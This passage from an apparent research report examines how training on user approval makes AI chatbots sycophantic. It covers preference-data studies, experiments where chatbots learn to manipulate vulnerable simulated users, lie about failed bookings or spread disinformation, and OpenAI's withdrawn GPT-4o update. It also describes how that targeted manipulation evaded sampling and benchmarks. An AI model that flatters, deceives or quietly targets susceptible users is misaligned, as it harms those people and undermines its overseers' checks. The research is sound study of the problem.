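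Optimizing answers with this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased two kinds, biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model chose less sycophantic answers, so it could apparently distinguish them but gave truthfulness too little weight by default.

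Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since re-examined the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, pointing out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic. They had a language model label the user's claims in three datasets as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then checked how often people chose the more agreeable answer. The last column covers only moral or interpersonal claims that the model labeled invalid.

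| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The remaining pairs were equally agreeable. Much of the overall preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, so the data only weakly support the idea that raters simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena is the most relevant exception, because its visitors vote on answers to their own questions, as users of a chat product do. They favoured agreement most strongly where someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and the gap grew from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones.

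Agreement alone does not explain these gaps. Arena answers usually come from two different chatbots, and the more agreeable one may also have written better. Sharma and colleagues used a regression to try to separate such features, but these figures do not separate them. None of the three datasets contains clicks, hearts or return visits, so they show how much sycophancy a reward model could learn from ordinary judgements, before any engagement signal enters the data.

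### What flattery does to the person who receives it

If people who get flattering advice want to come back, a company could select for sycophancy by measuring return visits, even if its raters disliked flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports the main experiments on this.

The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 11,587 prompts. The models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in a dispute, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, although the forum had ruled against every poster.

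The comparison counted only replies that took an explicit side. On general advice questions, a typical model gave about 885 such replies to 3,027 prompts, so the figures leave out most of its advice. The rate of inappropriate agreement also varied between models, from 0.18% to 47.88% across the 14 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The team had set up the chatbot to be either sycophantic or critical, and the sycophantic version endorsed people about as often as commercial models do. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points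 on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Live chat about a real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
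| Wish to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Making amends included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the dispute, half of those with a sycophantic adviser apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

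The effects were smaller in the live chats than in the imagined disputes, but went in the same direction. The second experiment reused replies from the first, and some participants were told that a person had written them. Participants trusted the source more when they believed it was human, but sycophancy changed their judgement about as much either way.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because pilot participants often read neutral replies as approval. The table therefore shows the difference between endorsement and criticism, and some of that difference may come from people resenting the critical adviser. After a single conversation, participants said whether they wanted to return, but nobody measured whether they did or whether they regretted the advice a month later.

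Even so, the result weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' case for relying on return visits, which depends on people being able to judge what a visit was worth. Participants rated advice more highly when it made them less willing to repair a relationship, and they often described the flattering adviser as objective or fair. A retention target could therefore discourage compulsive use and still reward sycophancy.

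Sycophancy and a warm tone had different effects. The first experiment also compared human-like, friendly wording with neutral wording, and tone did not significantly change how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or how much they wanted to return. So the cheerfulness that Meta's assistant learned from heart reactions does not necessarily distort people's judgement. But a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, showed that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

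### How much of it comes from preference training

If raters slightly favour agreement, one would expect models to become more sycophantic during the training stage that uses raters' preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) whose developers released a copy from every stage. The researchers tested each copy for three behaviours: giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and validating users who ask for personal advice.

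In all nine combinations of model and sycophancy test, the copy trained only to imitate example answers scored at least 92% as high as the copy with preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check rather than answers people approve of.

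Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models that accompanies agreement, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from the imitation stage. In a preliminary check, SHP, the Stanford collection of Reddit votes, scored below both the imitation data and the preference data in all three families. This is modest evidence against the idea that forum votes teach flattery, though the score reflects the content of the text rather than what a model would learn from the votes.

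Preference training may still contribute to sycophancy. The preferred answers in these datasets showed more of the pattern than the rejected ones. Many of the example answers also came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the smaller models may have inherited sycophancy from them. And the study covers ordinary training recipes for small models, none of which aimed to maximize users' reactions. Its main lesson here is that a sycophantic assistant may have learned the habit before its developer used any reward model.

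The wording of a reward can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive qualities that graders were likely to confuse with agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each quality.

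After 1,000 steps, the emphasized versions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, the suppressed ones 36.9%, and a version with neutral instructions 37.9%. The gap between emphasis and suppression was 0.3 points at step 10, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end, and it was still growing. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, some gaps were positive and others negative. A company that asks its graders to reward warm or engaging replies could encourage sycophancy by accident, even without behavioural data. But the effect in this experiment was small, even when the researchers chose the qualities most likely to cause it.

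Placing a short profile of the user before a question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across the 14 models, and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A social media company that gives its assistant such a profile could make it more sycophantic without changing the reward model.

### Training on simulated approval

The mild effects of ordinary preference data do not show what would happen if a developer trained a chatbot on its own users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Micah Carroll also led the theoretical work on systems that can change what people want.

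They started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. In each round the chatbot talked to simulated users, the users' reactions marked conversations as especially good or bad, and training made the good kind more likely. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works on single answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so it does not need pairs. The team built four settings in which they expected trouble:

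| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as a return to drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not reporting the failure | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of travelling |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
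| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds and got worse with further training. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviours also spread between topics within a setting, and often from one setting to another.

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. The team then made most users independent-minded, so that they approved of sound advice, and a minority gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in that group while giving everyone else proper advice. It told the groups apart using clues in each person's background, even without a description calling the person gullible. A policy that treats the two groups differently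 earns more approval than one that treats everyone alike.

Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. When 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would include two from this group on average, but would have a 13% chance of including none (0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.13). Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original.

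The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini review conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, although no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

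### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Williams and colleagues' experiments concern the goal route, since the chatbot learns to obtain approval. They resemble a chat product in that users rate the replies to their own requests, the chatbot has some information about each user, and nobody checks whether the approved advice was any good. A chatbot usually has no such information about paid raters, which makes it difficult to exploit any one rater's weaknesses.

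The reactions are less realistic. The users were language models told what to like, and the researchers chose situations where approval and good advice conflict. They acknowledge that the setting with harmful decisions is unrealistic, because the simulated user has a good time after making the wrong choice. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the results with 2% of users reacting this way suggest that a small minority would be enough.

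Real feedback is also much scarcer. Meta's users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages. If 2% of users were susceptible and reacted as often as everyone else, they would give about 20 hearts per million messages. Meta trained on 100,000 hearts, so about 2,000 would come from susceptible users. A large company could therefore have enough examples, but they would be spread over many topics, and only some would involve a conflict between approval and good advice. Meta's training also gave most of the weight to helpfulness and safety rewards, whereas the simulated experiment rewarded only approval unless the researchers added safety data.

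The result is therefore better evidence that training can produce targeted manipulation than that any deployed assistant has learned it. The theory also predicts that planning over longer conversations makes influence more rewarding, but this remains unconfirmed. When the researchers extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, harm did not increase much, which they attribute to unstable training. A test on real people would be more informative, but deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use would be hard to justify ethically.

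### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Advertisers and people who post on social media compete with rivals, and this competition could reward exaggeration even when no individual user is easy to manipulate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for simulated audiences by selling products from Amazon listings, campaigning for real congressional candidates, and writing social media posts about news articles.

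For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people with different personalities, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience saw only the messages, not the product listing or article, so it could not check whether their claims were true. GPT-4o compared the messages with the source material to find faults. The table covers the second version.

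| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Election | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
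| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media task. Both rose in both models, so faults increased in nine of the ten combinations. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the listing did not mention the material, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

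The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell by 29% in the same task. If each rate is based on one message per test item (1,024 in total), Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Its misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be due to chance.

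The sales results don't fit well with El and Zou's claim that competition causes the faults. With the simpler training method, Qwen's pitches won only 50.1% of comparisons with the untrained version, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Either the rise is noise or something other than winning caused it. Training a model on a random selection of its own messages would have shown how much of the change comes from this kind of training itself.

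Real people tended to agree with the simulated customers about what was persuasive. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions from Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This supports using simulated customers to measure appeal, but it does not show how real buyers would respond to a false claim once the product arrived.

Like Baidu's test with predicted conversions, these experiments concern the goal route within a single task. They make it more plausible that Meta's ad-writing model, which was trained on clicks, exaggerates, though Meta did not measure this. The experiments did not test either model on ordinary questions after training it in sales or politics, so they provide no evidence that the habit carries over to a general assistant.

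### When a narrow flaw in preference data spreads

A flaw that a reward model learns on one platform matters elsewhere only if the model applies it outside the subject where it arose. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that language models can generalize this way. A model trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for the same effect in reward models.

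The researchers used synthetic data rather than engagement data. A language model wrote 1,000 questions on medicine or on money, each with one sound answer and one plausible but harmful one, and the researchers marked the harmful answer as better in every pair. They trained two leading open reward models, a Llama and a Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2, on these pairs. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs that a different language model wrote about eight subjects, including law, sport and relationships.

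Before this training, the Llama version never preferred the harmful answer. It did so in 88% of pairs after medical training and 98% after financial training. The medically trained model chose harmful advice on 97% of legal questions but only 55% of relationship questions. On broader questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the model preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

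Developers would have had little warning from a standard test. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark that ByteDance and Alibaba used, the two altered models scored 78.5% and 79.0% overall, down from 83.8%. Both still beat the unaltered Qwen version. Their safety scores fell further, from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8%, but a developer who looked only at the overall score might well have used the models.

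Puri and Prakash also trained the chatbots underlying these reward models on the same pairs. After training, the Llama chatbot assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in 54% to 71% of pairs, depending on the data and method, up from 25% before training. The researchers conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models, but the two measures are not equivalent. A reward model's score is designed to rank answers, whereas the probability of a text also depends on how ordinary its wording is. When the chatbots wrote their own answers, those trained directly on preference pairs gave no misaligned ones.

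To see how the reversal happens, it helps to know how a reward model produces its number. It turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, which can be pictured as an arrow, and compares that arrow with a fixed arrow, *w*:

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

An answer scores higher when the angle α between it and the fixed arrow is smaller. In the original Llama version, sound answers were on average 78° from the arrow and harmful ones 93°. The first 10 of the 63 training steps closed 70% of that gap, but sound answers still scored higher. By the end of training, harmful answers were about one degree closer to the arrow than sound ones, so they scored higher.

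The control experiment is closer to platform data than the main one. Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite answer in each pair counted as better. This copy still ranked most harmful answers below sound ones, but the average gap in score shrank from 37 to 3. It preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of all pairs and 22% of the medical ones. The polite answers tended to be vaguer, for instance leaving out possible causes of a headache, and the harmful answers in the test were also more reassuring than the sound ones.

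A preference for pleasant wording, like the one Meta's reward model learned from heart reactions, might weaken other judgements in the same way. However, the copy hardly ever chose harmful answers on the broader questions.

The main result is weaker evidence about platforms, because real records would not favour harmful advice in every pair. The researchers varied the size of the dataset once, from 1,000 pairs to 1,500, but never the share of bad labels, so it is unknown whether 5% or 50% bad labels would be enough to produce the same effect. In Alibaba's experiments with StackExchange votes, training a reward model only on the pairs that a filter would have removed also reversed its judgement, but training on the full set improved its judgement.

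Puri and Prakash did not train a chatbot against any of their altered reward models. They cite a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made open models misaligned after brief preparatory training. That result makes it plausible that a chatbot would learn the reversed preferences.

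## Deployed assistants: the GPT-4o update and the companies' own records

Williams and colleagues invented users who rewarded bad advice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using training based partly on real users' approval. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI did not run a social network or a video feed at the time, so if its own diagnosis is right, user approval can distort an assistant even without a platform's reward model.

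### What went into the update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on May 2, 2025, and described the training in more detail.

OpenAI tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into a single model. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

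The April update included changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. But OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

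An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the original reward scores a flattering answer 1.0 below a frank one, and three changes to the training each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.4. Suppose also that the reference model gives the two answers equally often, and that the KL penalty has a β of 0.2. The ideal policy would then behave as follows:

| Changes included | Flattering answer's score minus frank answer's | How often the policy flatters |
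|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 1% |
| One | −0.6 | 5% |
| Two | −0.2 | 27% |
| All three | +0.2 | 73% |

The three changes together make flattery the usual answer, but an engineer who tested each one alone would see flattery rise by four percentage points and might miss or accept the increase.

OpenAI has published no figures to compare with this. It calls its explanation an early assessment and has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs signal, a test that would show how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. Meta's heart-reaction experiment is better evidence about what an approval signal does to a model. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. That fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results with short user profiles.

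### Why the tests did not stop it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, an A/B test on a small share of users, and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff who tried it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and now says that was the wrong decision.

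The A/B test measured thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The first two measure approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to win. A test like this can confirm that the training worked, but it can't show that users are approving of the wrong things. The problem with Meta's version 12 was easier to detect because its reward score rose while engagement did not.

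OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each chat. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version.

The problem became apparent to the public much faster than it did in the A/B test. One likely reason is that flattery is easier to recognize when someone else receives it. A person in an A/B test sees only replies to their own messages, whereas people on social media could compare replies or test ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

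### How OpenAI chose the version

That example comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

According to the investigation, engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four unnamed employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found that HH did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users too much.

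OpenAI's own account supports the outline of this story, including the good A/B results, the testers' unease and the decision to launch anyway. It mentions patterns of use but not daily return. OpenAI does track return visits, though. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times on the record that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, over objections from colleagues who saw no reason to care how many people used the product. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Only the claim that return visits counted in HH's favour depends on anonymous sources.

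If those sources are right, the choice of HH is an example of the goal route in a general assistant. It would also fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that people want to return to an adviser who flatters them. But HH won on preference as well as return visits, and the employees' account doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI might have released it even without counting the visits.

OpenAI replaced HH by going back to GG, an update from late March that it described as more balanced, but GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A reward signal that first appeared in the April update can't explain sycophancy in a model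 from March, so something else must have contributed.

### User signals before and after April

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes an approach that OpenAI called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. The reporters' sources are unnamed people involved in the training.

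If they are right, users' approval had shaped GPT-4o well before April, and the thumbs signal added to that influence. OpenAI's first account is consistent with this, because it describes learning from user signals as a normal part of how the company teaches its models.

When users choose between two answers side by side, both answers respond to the same message, which avoids one weakness of Meta's heart data. But the person choosing also wrote the message, as on Chatbot Arena, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the clearest signs that people prefer misplaced agreement.

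Chatbot Arena, since renamed LM Arena, also contributed to GPT-4o's success. Early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on the model. When OpenAI entered an early version anonymously on LM Arena, visitors liked it far more than expected. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that training on user signals had also produced a "wow" increase in daily users. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

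According to these accounts, people chose the model's answers more often, but it didn't improve much on anything else OpenAI measured. This doesn't prove reward hacking, because tests of science and reasoning barely measure whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read. For someone drafting an email, the answer that people prefer may well be the better one. But without larger gains on other measures, OpenAI had little independent evidence of what users were responding to.

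In December 2025, about seven months after the rollback, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues quote his memo in the Journal, including his example of where the company should be, at the top of the LM Arena rankings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms from its own sources that Altman sent a memo calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. But Bloomberg also reported that he did not specify which fixes should come first, so the Journal is the only source for the instruction about user signals.

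According to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not carry too much weight, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. An adjustment like this could plausibly help, since the trouble in April came from the balance between signals rather than the presence of any one. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals before or after the adjustment.

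### Did these habits come from social media?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI hired thousands of people after ChatGPT's launch, many of them from technology companies that aim to keep users looking at a screen. Fidji Simo, a former Meta executive, led OpenAI's product work and signed its principles on advertising. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that she has since left.

Researchers have moved as well. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper about Meta's AI characters, has 22 authors. Among them, Zhongyao Ma (one of two joint second authors) and Alexander McCauley are now at OpenAI, and Anchit Gupta is at xAI.

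This is evidence that people who know the methods now work at companies that make general assistants, but it doesn't show what they build there. They may work on something unrelated. If they do work on reward models, what they learned at Meta about the weaknesses of user reactions could make those models less sycophantic. That knowledge could have helped OpenAI with its GPT-4o update in April 2025. Once Meta had published the paper, OpenAI could also have learned this without hiring anyone, so staff movement is only one way methods spread.

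OpenAI's practice of judging versions by return visits is easier to trace, but it did not clearly come from social media. Turley, who introduced the measurements, had worked at the file-storage company Dropbox and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Most companies with a consumer app count how many people come back, so OpenAI could have learned the practice from almost any of them.

### What the lawsuits allege

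Families of people who killed themselves or became delusional while using ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times counted five suits over deaths. The Times had also found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

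The suits concern GPT-4o in general, not only the version OpenAI withdrew. Their claim about the company's motives remains an allegation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but it says the extent to which chatbots cause such crises is unsettled, since some of the people affected might have become ill anyway.

Better evidence comes from a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For a month, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign that someone is doing well, which is a problem for a company that treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the worse outcomes, since heavy use may be a result of loneliness as much as a cause of it.

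A/B tests are also unlikely to detect harm to a small group. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, but only about 70 people in an A/B test with 100,000 users. A version could seriously harm all 70 and barely change the average rating. The rating might even rise if those users liked what they were told, as the susceptible minority did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

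### What changed after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's public release notes show that it has kept at least part of the last promise. According to the notes, in January 2026 it reduced how long its reasoning models think by default because users preferred faster responses. OpenAI also disclosed that it had shortened another setting by mistake and then corrected it. Users' preferences therefore still influence ChatGPT's defaults, though the risk in this case is lower-quality answers rather than flattery or longer chats.

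The company also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. This should help reduce flattery that people enjoy once and regret later. But according to Carroll and colleagues' theory, a system that optimizes over a longer period has more to gain from changing what people want. A lot depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it asks people months later whether the advice was good, it will learn something it can't learn from return visits.

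GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable by design. A comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it was also better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

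Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI missed another target, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Neither target is an engagement objective that a model is trained or selected to achieve, and a company can gain users by making its product faster or cheaper. But such a target gives the people who choose between versions a reason to prefer the one that brings users back.

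### What the companies have promised

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The same day, it began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) makes a firmer promise: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI was then about to test ads at the bottom of answers for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It has since begun the test under the same principles.

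Ads give OpenAI a new reason to want longer conversations, since each extra answer is another place to show an ad. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought the company would probably keep its other advertising promises in the short term, but that this one looked harder to keep.

OpenAI's promise covers only time spent, which is one engagement signal among several. According to the employees, HH won because users preferred its answers and came back to it more often. A company could choose a version on both grounds without looking at how long people stayed, so keeping this promise would not have prevented the April update.

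OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, limits what the assistant may aim for. One of the highest-ranking rules in the October 2025 edition forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for their own sake. In the accompanying example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the right answer is that the free one may be enough. Another passage tells the assistant not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant".

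Rules for the assistant don't apply to the people who choose which model to release. Even a model that doesn't aim to keep anyone talking may be the candidate that users return to most. OpenAI also states that its released models don't yet fully follow the rules. The April update was an earlier example, since it was sycophantic even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy at the time.

Anthropic addresses engagement more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith write there that Claude should avoid flattery and should not foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" against a person's real interest. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would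 endorse it on reflection. For example, a programmer who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also tell them that other sources of support matter.

This is close to the distinction that Kleinberg and colleagues draw between a user's impulsive and considered sides. What a person would endorse on reflection is also harder to measure than minutes or visits, because logs don't record it. Anthropic says that the constitution plays a crucial role in training, and that it will use its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution. The passage on engagement sets a standard for Claude's conduct but doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular way of choosing between versions. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, not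 those it builds for specialized uses.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test whether a model behaves as its developer says it should. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a large-scale test that turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collected answers from 16 models, and used language models to judge whether the answers followed the rules. OpenAI says one reason it publishes its rules is to give people something concrete to examine and question.

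The same method could show whether an assistant flatters people, ends its replies with lines meant to prompt another message, or discourages them from logging off. It would work less well for behaviors that appear only with certain users or after hours of conversation. AI judges may also share the preferences of the models they assess.

However, such tests can't show how a company trained or chose a model. To check a promise about optimization, an outsider would need to know which signals went into the reward, how much weight each had, and which live measures the company used to decide on the launch. For the April update, OpenAI named one of the signals and three of the measures, but only after a public failure, and it gave no weights or results.

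Existing laws do little to fill the gap. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, which would be hard to show for an assistant that is merely too agreeable. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document what a model is designed to optimize for, but they have to give that documentation only to regulators who ask for it, not to the public. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to give users known to be minors a similar reminder and a suggestion to take a break. An earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging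 more use, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.
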